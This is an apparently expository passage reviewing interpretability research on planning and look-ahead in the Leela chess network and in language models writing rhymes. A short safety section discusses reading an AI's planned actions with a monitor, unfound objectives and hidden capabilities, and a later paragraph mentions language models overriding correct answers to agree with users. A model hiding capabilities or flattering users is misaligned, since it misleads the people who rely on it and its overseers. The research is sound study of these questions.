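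This is a large effect for changing one of about 1.5 million attention values. But in most puzzles the same change has an effect of less than 1.5, so the network must often use other routes or depend less on the third move.

Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after it has moved. By inspecting attention patterns, the researchers identified 22 "knight heads", 27 "bishop heads" and 29 "rook heads", which they call *piece movement heads*. From a given square, each head attends mostly to the squares that its piece could reach from there. If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could pass information from h4 to the squares that the rook would then attack.

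To test this, they blocked information leaving the third move's landing square in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They left open the connection to the square the piece comes from, so the network could still represent the move itself but not its consequences. They used only puzzles whose best line continues past the third move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

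The contrast between pieces makes it unlikely that the blocking just damaged an important square. But piece movement heads probably also do simpler jobs, such as tracking which pieces currently attack each other, and nobody has separated these jobs from look-ahead.

### Reading the third move

The pattern of attention in L12H12 suggested a design for a probe. The probe takes the square t where the first move lands and gives every square y on the board a score,

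score(y) = h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c

where h_y and h_t are the activations at the two squares, U and V are learned matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned constant. The square with the highest score is the prediction for where the third move lands. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

The first probe scored 92% on the trained network and 15% on the copy with random weights. It reached its best score after layer 12, on puzzles it had not trained on. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the test and reached 90%. Such high accuracy is only possible because the puzzles have one clear best line and the network finds it, so accuracy would probably be much lower on ordinary positions.

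The chess probe has not been used successfully to write a different plan into the network, as probes were in the Sokoban studies. In *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that removing the direction the probe reads often spoils the network's play, but that random changes to the activations have similarly large effects. Jenner's team also had no result in which adding the probe's vectors made the network choose a specific different move.

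The probe therefore supports the first of the five claims, that the network represents future actions. Patching and ablation support the second, that these representations drive its choice of move, at least in puzzles like these. This second set of evidence is less direct than in Sokoban, because the interventions make the network less likely to play the right move instead of making it play a specific alternative chosen by the researchers.

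### Longer lines and different types of puzzle

The filtering also raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square, from 47% to 83%. In these puzzles, the player usually sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. When Jenner and colleagues looked separately at puzzles where the first two squares differ, nearly all the effects were weaker. The result for L12H12 reversed, with the single attention value mattering less than the other 4,095 together.

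Cruz studied this dependence further by labelling puzzles according to where the moves land. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles, while 111 puzzles depended more on two heads in layer 11. No single head had a strong effect in 122 or 123 puzzles. L12H12 was also more important when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more important when it did not.

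Cruz also looked further ahead and found that the fifth move's square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a moderate one in 11234 puzzles and almost none in 11233 puzzles. The effect seems to depend on the previous two moves. It is largest when the opponent has just captured on the square the player moved to, and smallest when the player is about to move to the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz found roughly the same order for third moves and, less clearly, for seventh moves.

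Rules learned separately for each depth would be unlikely to share this order, which suggests that one mechanism operates at several depths. But this mechanism appears to handle only particular kinds of exchange, whereas a general search procedure should work about as well whether or not two moves share a square.

According to the paper's abstract, the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead". That count includes the move the network is choosing now and three moves by the opponent, so the seventh is the player's third move after the present one. The evidence for the seventh move is thin. Cruz had only 2,200 seven-move puzzles, even after relaxing the filter. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and the probe for it did only slightly better than on a random network. The evidence for the fifth move is much stronger, though only in some types of puzzle.

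Cruz's probes also decoded the opponent's moves with high accuracy, even though patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. The network apparently represents the opponent's moves, but neither study showed that it uses them to choose its own move.

### Whether the network compares two lines

Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle. A network could find that line without comparing alternatives, by checking one promising line and falling back on a safe move if it fails. Cruz therefore looked for puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, each followed by its own clear continuation. The network had to assign a probability of at least 30% to each first move and at least 70% to each later move. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and Cruz excluded checkmates and easy puzzles. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles,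 609 met the conditions.

Cruz then patched the squares belonging to one line and measured the effect on the other. Patching the square where B lands consistently raised the odds of A, and vice versa. Patching the square of the third move in B's line often raised the odds of A too.

The first result is almost automatic and doesn't require the network to compare moves A and B, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%. Suppose A and B have 45% each and the other moves share 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%, a gain of 0.73 in A's log odds.

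The second result is more informative. B's score evidently depends on information stored on the square where B's follow-up lands, and lowering that score shifts the choice towards A. Patching that square should have hurt A as well if the information there concerned the position in general, because Cruz also used altered boards that are bad for both first moves. Consistent with this, L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line in these puzzles, with no significant crossover between the lines.

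The simplest reading is that the network scores each first move partly by the moves that follow it, and that the output layer favours the higher score. That would be a minimal form of the third claim, that the network compares alternative plans, but the data are too limited to establish this reading. The plotted results cover four types of puzzle, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples, less than half of the 609. Cruz writes in the introduction that corrupting one line often leads the network to pick the other, but the results give average changes in log odds, not how often the preferred move changed. Cruz also did not test whether strengthening a rejected line would lead the network to choose it.

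Jenner told Filan about another test, which the team tried on a few puzzles but never published. Each position had two first moves that could start a checkmate. The network still evaluated the position as winning when the researchers disrupted one of these moves, but when they disrupted both, the evaluation dropped by more than the two separate effects would predict. A network that takes the better of two lines would behave like this, whereas one that averages them should become less confident after losing either. The test also avoids the problem with probabilities, because the network doesn't have to divide its estimate of who is winning among the moves. The result would be good evidence that the network compares lines if it held up across many puzzles, but the team found it hard to generate suitable ones automatically.

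In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with sparse components that break the computation into separate features. For each of the network's two most probable moves in a position, they found the 100 features whose removal most affected the move's probability. They measured the overlap between the two sets as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets.

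| Positions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Random positions from real games | 7.05% |
| Network strongly prefers one move | 1.63% |
| Network is undecided | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7.05% means that about 13 of each move's 100 features are shared. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network reasons about its candidate moves in parallel. This would be consistent with a search that extends several lines at once, but the output layer also encourages parallel processing because it scores every move from its own two squares. The features need not involve future moves either, and many represent relations on the present board, such as which squares an enemy rook defends. In one position with an immediate checkmate available, copying the rook-defense feature onto the mating square lowered the probability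 of the mating move from 28.8% to 9.3%.

Lin and colleagues show one example of their method recovering the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues reported. A stronger test of whether the network compares lines of play would be to find such look-ahead behind each of its top two moves in the same position, then alter one of the two lines.

### Look-ahead or very good pattern recognition

Soon after the 2024 results appeared, a critic objected that a network could produce all of them by recognising patterns that span several moves. It might learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the king is in the corner, the queen covers the king's escape square and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions one at a time, such as a bishop that can drop back to block the rook. Its choice would still depend on whether a rook can use h4, so patching h4 would hurt it as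 much as it would hurt a network that works through the moves. But if training never included a blocking bishop, the pattern-matching network would play the sacrifice even where the block makes it fail, while a network that works through the moves could find the block.

Cruz concedes that the experiments do not settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. Jenner sees the two as ends of a spectrum. A rule might apply only to a king on h8, to a king in any corner, or to any trapped piece, and a general enough rule starts to resemble an algorithm. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads have similar functions across a wide range of positions.

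The objection is stronger against search than against look-ahead as defined here. A rule that recognises "sacrifice now, then checkmate with the rook on h4" uses a specific future move to choose the present one, however the network learned it. The probe also decodes the future move with the same set of matrices across thousands of different puzzles, which would be unlikely if every pattern had its own format. It remains unknown how well the mechanism handles combinations that were absent from training. To test this, one could train a new network to predict both good moves and forced checkmates, leaving one type of checkmate out of the checkmate task only. If the network looks ahead using the moves it already knows, it should still recognise that checkmate.

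Two other studies from 2026 are consistent with either view. *Chessformer* (2026) describes features in a related chess model that respond to forks and pins, most strongly on the squares involved. A pattern-matcher would have such features, but a search could use them too. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines an eight-layer network whose weights stay fixed while its skill level varies. As the level rises, the attention heads that matter most for knight forks lie in deeper layers. Stronger play apparently uses more steps of computation, even for a tactic that a network could learn from geometry alone. However, those steps could refine a heuristic instead of tracing future moves.

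Go would be a good game for telling search from pattern recognition, because it has *ladders*, long forced sequences whose outcome can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. In 2023, Haoxing Du used causal tests on Leela Zero, a Go network, and traced its judgement of ladders to a very small set of components. Identifying these components does not by itself show whether they follow the sequence move by move or recognise its shape.

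The chess results also cover a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show no effect, even after filtering. The team could explain many of these cases individually, but Jenner thought readers might reasonably find those explanations unconvincing. Jenner guesses that the network always does some look-ahead and that heuristics often determine the move without it.

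Nobody has worked out Leela's algorithm either. In the Sokoban agent, researchers have identified the weights that extend a route and the ones that make it backtrack. In Leela, they have found a few attention heads that carry information between moves, but they don't know how the network generates a line or evaluates the final position as good.

### The missing objective and the relevance to safety

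The fourth claim requires an objective that the network uses to rank its plans, and no one has found one in Leela. The network estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss, but in a separate output that does not feed into the policy output. The two outputs share earlier layers, which could contain an objective, but the experiments did not test for one. Jenner never expected to find a compact representation of winning, and thinks it quite unlikely that the network contains a search that someone could retarget.

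This is one reason Jenner considers the results scientifically interesting but only mildly useful for AI safety. Jenner mainly wanted to interpret complex algorithms at a high level of abstraction, and was only partly motivated by concern about catastrophic risk from AI. Jenner told Filan that the project's effect on such risk is "probably not that amazing". Chess is also an unusually clean setting, and planning in a language model might look quite different.

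Reading an AI's future actions could still be useful without knowing its objective. If its present action made sense only as preparation for a harmful one, a monitor that could read the later action might give a warning. Jenner accepts this in principle but points out that the chess experiments relied heavily on knowing the answers beforehand. The researchers trained their probe on puzzles where a stronger engine had already supplied the correct line. For an AI acting in the real world, researchers may have no examples where they know for sure why it did something. Even for Leela, Jenner doubts that the results so far could show whether the network is trying to win or pursuing another objective that usually coincides with winning.

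## Chess positions where the network finds the winning move but plays another

In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found puzzles that fit Jenner's guess that heuristics often determine Leela's move. The first version, posted in August 2025, reported that the correct move sometimes ranks first in the middle of the network but not at the output. The late 2026 version, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, investigates why, using the same 15-layer network that Jenner and colleagues studied.

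### Reading a move from each layer

The *logit lens* shows what a network would answer if it stopped early. Normally, the output stage receives the activations from the last layer. An experimenter instead gives that stage the activations from an earlier layer and reads off the probabilities. This can work because each layer of a transformer adds to the existing activations instead of replacing them, so different layers tend to store information in similar formats.

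Leela needs an adapted version. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each part adds its result u to the activations h and then rescales the total:

h_new = Norm(2.34 · h + u)

In most language models, the rescaling doesn't change the running total itself, so an experimenter can send the total from any layer straight to the output stage. Leela's output stage is built to take activations that have gone through every rescaling step. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set u to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling. They also dropped the constants that the later rescaling steps normally add. Keeping these constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

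*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for some language models, partly because layers may represent the same feature differently. The *tuned lens* corrects for this by training a translation from each layer to the final output. Sandmann and colleagues did not use it, because a translation trained to reproduce the final answer would tend to hide the disagreements they wanted to study.

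A chess tournament tested whether the readings from every layer, numbered 0 to 14, were meaningful. Each layer's reading always played its top move, and each pairing played 400 games.

| Move read from | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

The six layers after layer 5 add only 124 points, while the last three add 1,151. This larger gain begins at layer 12, which contains L12H12, the attention head that links the third move to the first. This is consistent with the idea that the network computes later moves in its middle layers and then uses them to choose the current move. But other parts of the late layers could also produce much of the gain.

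Leela's ranking of the legal moves also changes late. The correlation between each layer's ranking and the final ranking is negative in the early layers, stays low until about layer 12 and then rises sharply. A move can therefore rank first for much of the forward pass but not at the end. In the GPT-2 language models, the equivalent correlation rises almost steadily from layer to layer.

### Forgotten puzzles

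Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. The line had to be at least three moves long, counting both players' moves. A weaker network had to give the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. The full network also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% when the game reached that move, which excludes puzzles where the network would not continue correctly after the first move.

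Filtering left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, where the network finds the winning move but plays another, and 23,601 puzzles that it solved. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning the player is at some point worse off in material than at the start. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check, instead of the solution's first move.

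In one of them, the player's queen can capture on f1 with check and force checkmate. Two other columns of probabilities help to show what happens to this move:

| Reading | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 (loses) | Queen retreats to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
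| Output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The winning move ranks first after the first layer, which is too early for the look-ahead mechanism to have found it. The early layers seem to favour queen captures in general. At layer 12, the network distinguishes the capture that works from the one that doesn't, which is better evidence of calculation. The last two layers then replace the winning capture with a retreat that leaves the player almost five pawns behind, according to Stockfish.

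Sometimes the replacement move is less damaging. In another puzzle, the probability of a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88% at layer 10 to 61% at layer 13 and 12% in the output. The network instead plays a rook check that keeps the game about level.

The network fails 1,144 puzzles in a general set of 10,000. Based on the published recovery rates, about 450 of these are forgotten. In the rest, no layer ranked the right move first. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes and ages.

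### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Failed look-ahead might explain why the network doesn't play the winning move. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on these puzzles. Again, patching the squares where the third and later moves land had an unusually large effect on the first move. Zeroing the single number in L12H12 that links the third move to the first lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, as it had in the original study. In the queen puzzle, this change cut the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes predicted the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

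In forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead mechanism still operates, and its information still raises the correct move's probability. Look-ahead was counted as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. By this measure, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching.

This does not mean that look-ahead had put the correct move on top, which Sandmann and colleagues tested separately in 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the link in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the other 4,095 links in the same head. Also cutting a similar link in a layer 13 head that Cruz had identified raised the 29.9% to 44.4%.

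Sandmann and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds, because look-ahead information can take other routes. That is reasonable, but more than half of the puzzles remain unexplained. In some of them, the network may have favoured the winning move only because it was a capture or a check, as the early layers of the queen puzzle suggest. The claim that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" is well supported for a large minority of these puzzles and plausible for the others.

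A separate output of the network estimates the player's chance of winning. This estimate averages 21.6% in the forgotten positions and 63.0% in the solved ones. When the network is run again after the winning move, the average for the forgotten positions rises to 75.6%, so the network can detect the win one move later even though its estimate is low when it chooses a move.

The network can give a low estimate even when it has found the solution, because this output is trained to predict how games end. If the network is likely to choose the wrong move, a low winning chance is accurate. Averaging the estimates for the positions after each legal move, weighted by the network's move probabilities, gives 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of that 23.0% comes from the probability the network still gives the winning move.

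### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favor safe moves, which is usually sensible but wrong when the solution is a sacrifice. They could not read the network's own concept of safety, so they borrowed measures from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine that still evaluated positions with hand-written formulas. These measures score features such as each side's king safety and threats.

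For a feature c and a layer ℓ, they calculated the average change that the layer's preferred moves would produce:

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(after m) − c(now)]

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 40 points and a retreat raises it by 20. A layer that gives the sacrifice 75% and the retreat 25% scores −25. If the output reverses these probabilities, it scores +5, a shift towards the safer move.

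In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers tended to favour moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This is only a correlation, since the late layers also change in many other ways.

To test the cause, the researchers steered the network by changing its activations. They calculated the direction in a layer's activations that would most increase the output's preference for a feature, averaged over ordinary positions instead of puzzles. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this direction on all 64 squares. The best setting reduced the preference for limiting the opponent's threats, using a vector at layer 13 half as long as a typical activation. It raised the solve rate on the general puzzle set from 88.6% to 92.4% on puzzles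 they had not used to choose the strength.

They then applied this setting to the forgotten puzzles, leaving out the 53 that were also in the general set. The network now solved 71.7% of the rest.

Adding any large vector can change a network's choices, so the researchers also tested 50 random vectors, choosing the strength of each in the same way. Three of the four safety features did much better than the random average at every layer tested. The fourth, the player's own king safety, helped only in the last layers. When the researchers selected the best-performing combination of feature, layer and strength from all of Stockfish's features, it used a safety feature in all 200 random splits of the puzzles.

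With steering, the network solved 519 more puzzles on the general set but failed 129 that it had previously solved. In roughly 240 of the 519, no layer had originally ranked the right move first, so the late layers had no earlier solution to override. Steering solved 34.4% of all such puzzles. Part of the improvement must come from making the network more willing to attack, which helps because puzzle solutions are usually attacking moves.

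In the forgotten puzzles, 98.3% of solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so steering may simply favour such moves, whatever their risk. Sandmann and colleagues found that Stockfish features that better distinguish these types of move also tend to steer better. But three of the four safety features steered better than this relationship predicts, so safety seems to matter beyond the type of move, although the two are hard to separate.

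Steering at layer 2 gives more direct evidence for an override. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles from the general set, but the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the final layer. If the steering had helped the network find better solutions, the gain should have appeared sooner.

The steering vectors come from Stockfish's features and from their effect on the output, so the steering results show that weakening a preference for safety is enough to restore many solutions, but they don't identify the weights or attention heads that normally produce the preference. Stockfish's features describe only the position one move later, and Leela may represent safety very differently. All the causal tests used one network, and its unusual rescaling makes it hard to know whether the override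 comes from chess, this type of transformer or something more general.

"Late override" describes some of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles better than others. The correct move still leads at layer 13 in only 43.7% of them, and in the rest it has lost its lead before the final layer.

### Whether training asked for the wrong move

The policy network learns to predict the output of a tree search. If that search preferred safe moves in these positions, the network would only be doing what it was trained to do. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with its original training settings.

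The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move and visited it more than any other move in 99.4% of puzzles. The network's output gave that move a median probability of only 15.9%. In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the reading from layer 13 was closer to the search result than the final output was, as measured by the network's training loss. So the last layer made the network worse at its training task on most of these positions.

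On solved puzzles, layer 13 was closer in only 7.3% of cases. This fits the researchers' explanation that the network learned a preference that usually helps and applied it in rare positions where it doesn't. They think these positions probably never occurred in training. The test is a reconstruction, since the finished network guided these searches while the real training data must have come from other networks. Even so, such a lopsided search result makes a faulty training target an unlikely explanation.

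The full engine usually corrects the mistake, because its search tries the winning move and evaluates the resulting position. It solves 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with a budget of 8 positions and 99.1% with 2,048. Taking the suggested moves from layer 13 instead raises the 8-position result to 75.3%. This would be a poor general fix, because layer 13 alone plays about 600 rating points worse than the full network.

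### Containing a planner and acting on it

These puzzles separate the question of whether a network contains a mechanism that works out future moves from the question of whether that mechanism decides what the network does. A test of the mesa-optimizer hypothesis could easily confuse the two. An experimenter who had found only L12H12 and its links would expect the network to play the winning move, but it plays a different one, and anyone who saw only that move might conclude that the network had not looked ahead at all.

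The second of the five claims, that representations of future actions drive the choice, must therefore be a matter of degree. In the queen puzzle, the link in L12H12 makes the winning move several times more likely, but the network still gives a retreat a much higher probability. Patching and ablation measure this kind of influence. To find out how often the mechanism overrides the network's heuristics, an experimenter also needs positions where the two favour different moves.

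Suppose researchers found a complete search inside a network, with an objective that ranked its plans. If later layers often replaced the search's choice with a habitual one, the objective would predict the network's behaviour poorly. Retargeting the search might also have little effect on the network's actions, even if the edit changed the search exactly as intended.

Harmless behaviour does not show that a network has no search, or that its search is harmless. Different inputs, or a small edit such as the steering vector, could weaken whatever normally overrides the search. Sandmann and colleagues raise this concern about hidden capabilities in other models, but the chess results show only that a useful capability can stay hidden.

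The researchers expect similar conflicts in networks trained on other broad collections of data. They cite work on language models in which the correct answer can be read from the middle layers, but late layers replace it because the prompt contains false examples or the model has learned to agree with the user. Leela's tree search can correct such a mistake before the engine moves, but a language model that answers directly has no search to correct it.

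## Evidence of planning inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a forward pass for each. If it plans during those passes, the plan is harder to find than a Sokoban agent's, because text has no board on which researchers can map the plan. A story can reach the same ending through thousands of different sentences, and nobody knows in advance which facts about the ending a model would represent, or at which word it would represent them.

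Much text is also predictable without a plan. After "Madison Square Garden is located in New", almost any model will continue with "York". Activations that encode "York" one word early may reflect only a familiar phrase.

A language model can also plan externally, in written reasoning. Its internal planning could span several forward passes, because each pass can use activations from earlier ones. For example, a model could form a plan at one word and follow it over the next ten without writing it down.

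### Reading later words from earlier activations

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the upcoming text they could read from the activations at a single token in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. In their example, they copied the activations at the final "in" of "Madison Square Garden is located in" into a run on a second, unrelated prompt and checked whether the model then produced "New York City". The method worked best when they trained the second prompt to bring out the information.

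The best version recovered the token after next with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for guessing each token from the one before it. Accuracy depended heavily on the probability the model gave its next token. It was 95% when that probability was above 90%, and 26% when it was below 30%. Pal and colleagues also tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly. The activations contain information about later words, which is enough for the first of the five claims, but much of that information may concern phrases whose endings are predictable from their first words.

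Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one. They argue that decoding a later word from the model's activations is not evidence of planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, although counting requires no plan.

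Their example of the difference is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" with or without that representation, so it has not planned backward. Backward planning corresponds to the second claim, that representations of future actions drive the present choice, because it requires the later word to affect the word the model writes now.

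### Candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Text has no board, but rhyming couplets partly make up for this because the first line determines roughly where the planned word will go and how it will sound. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line freely and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

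To trace the computation, the researchers trained a more readable replacement for part of the network, with 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They followed which features activated which others, then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

The model was already working on the rhyme at the newline token, before it began the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later helped produce the final word. They also activated features for comparisons, which favoured the word "like" in the middle of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model drop the comparison and write about a powerful habit instead.

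They also injected words the model had not been considering. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline, and the next line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" or described the path of a lone white rabbit. Some lines fit the injected word less well, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". In the carrot couplet, steering had an effect only at the newline, so the network stored the planned word there.

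This is good evidence for the first two claims in these poems. A representation of the last word affects both that word and the words before it, and suppressing the representation shows that the model was using it on its own. It is less clear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their replacement network missed some or because the model sometimes improvises. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the paper presents the successes.

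### Preparing for the last word in open models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only because the word after it should be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the others fell in between.

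In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying the features by five corrected many of the models' mistakes. Multiplying random features did not help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying the word's features had much effect where the right answer was "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

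The "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" mostly indirectly, through other features that favour one article over the other. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the "accountant" features while holding the model's other features fixed, and the effect became much weaker. The model could also be treating "an accountant" as one long word. A similar explanation is less plausible for a second task, where the model has to work out how many dogs are left before choosing between "is" and "are". Several of the smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

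Each of these plans covers only one word. When writing couplets, the Qwen models mostly improvised, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to do. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line of verse caused the model to retrieve the sound it had to match from the first line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. In the larger models, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the criterion for forward planning. To test for backward planning, they compared the second line written under steering with the original one. They removed the last word of each and had the model supply it, still steering towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to fit the new rhyme,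 that line should have led to the rhyme more often than the original did, as "like a starving" leads to "rabbit" more readily than "a powerful" does. The two lines led to it at similar rates.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a new rhyme by editing its activations at a single token. When they did this at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

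To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the models fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models produced that rhyme at similar rates. Steering at the end of a question also changed whether the models wrote "a" or "an" before the answer. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

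The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test if only its last few words prepare for the rhyme. In one example, steering changed the ending "every trick" to "sun and rain", and "rain" is easy to guess after "sun and". In Gemma2 9B, they traced the effect to two attention heads that influence the text mainly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder to pass, because the steering already pushes both versions of the line towards the new rhyme and could hide modest preparation. They also found features for specific upcoming words in a few couplets, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Both sets of results are consistent with models preparing for a rhyme over a few words but rarely over a whole line.

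### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Steering at the last word of the first line has another weakness. If an edit makes the model treat "pain" as "sick", the second line will rhyme with "sick" even if the model doesn't select a rhyme until the end of that line. The edit changes the word the model has to rhyme with, so the new rhyme need not come from a plan.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore focused on the newline token, which has no sound of its own. They distinguish two properties a token position can have. It contains a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can read the coming rhyme word from it much better than from other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing its activations with those from a run on a different rhyme substantially redirects the model towards that rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families,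 with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

In ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, probes at the newline predicted that word far more accurately. They also beat probes at the next token by a margin that grew with model size. In Gemma-3, this margin rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

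For the patching test, a pair of prompts might have first lines ending in "fright" and "fear". Ma and Rui ran the "fright" prompt but inserted activations from the "fear" run at one position, in every layer, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". These are the results for the largest models, with one smaller Gemma for comparison:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
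|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B passed the stricter test. At about layer 30 of its 62, control over the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads that copy information between the two tokens. When they replaced only the information these heads copied, the model produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activations at the newline in the single best layer. The patching figures are imprecise because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other 13 models is too large to be due to sampling chance.

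Information about the rhyme can also be read from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B at the newline, but changing it has almost no effect, because both models use the rhyme word itself when they produce the rhyme.

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the newline might encode only the rhyme sound, copied from the first line, and not a specific word. Ma and Rui measured how the line ended but not whether its earlier words changed. Maar and colleagues did measure changes in the earlier words. They could steer strongly at the newline in only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, and in both the edit also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. Together, the two studies support the second claim for Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui caution that their patches may influence the model in a way that its own activations at the newline normally do not.

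### Larger models and separate mechanisms

Size helps, but it is not the only factor, since Gemma2 9B uses the newline and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning improves before backward planning as models grow. They suggest that backward planning is difficult because a model has to learn how to prepare for each kind of word in each kind of sentence, and that it may do this only after running out of simpler ways to improve.

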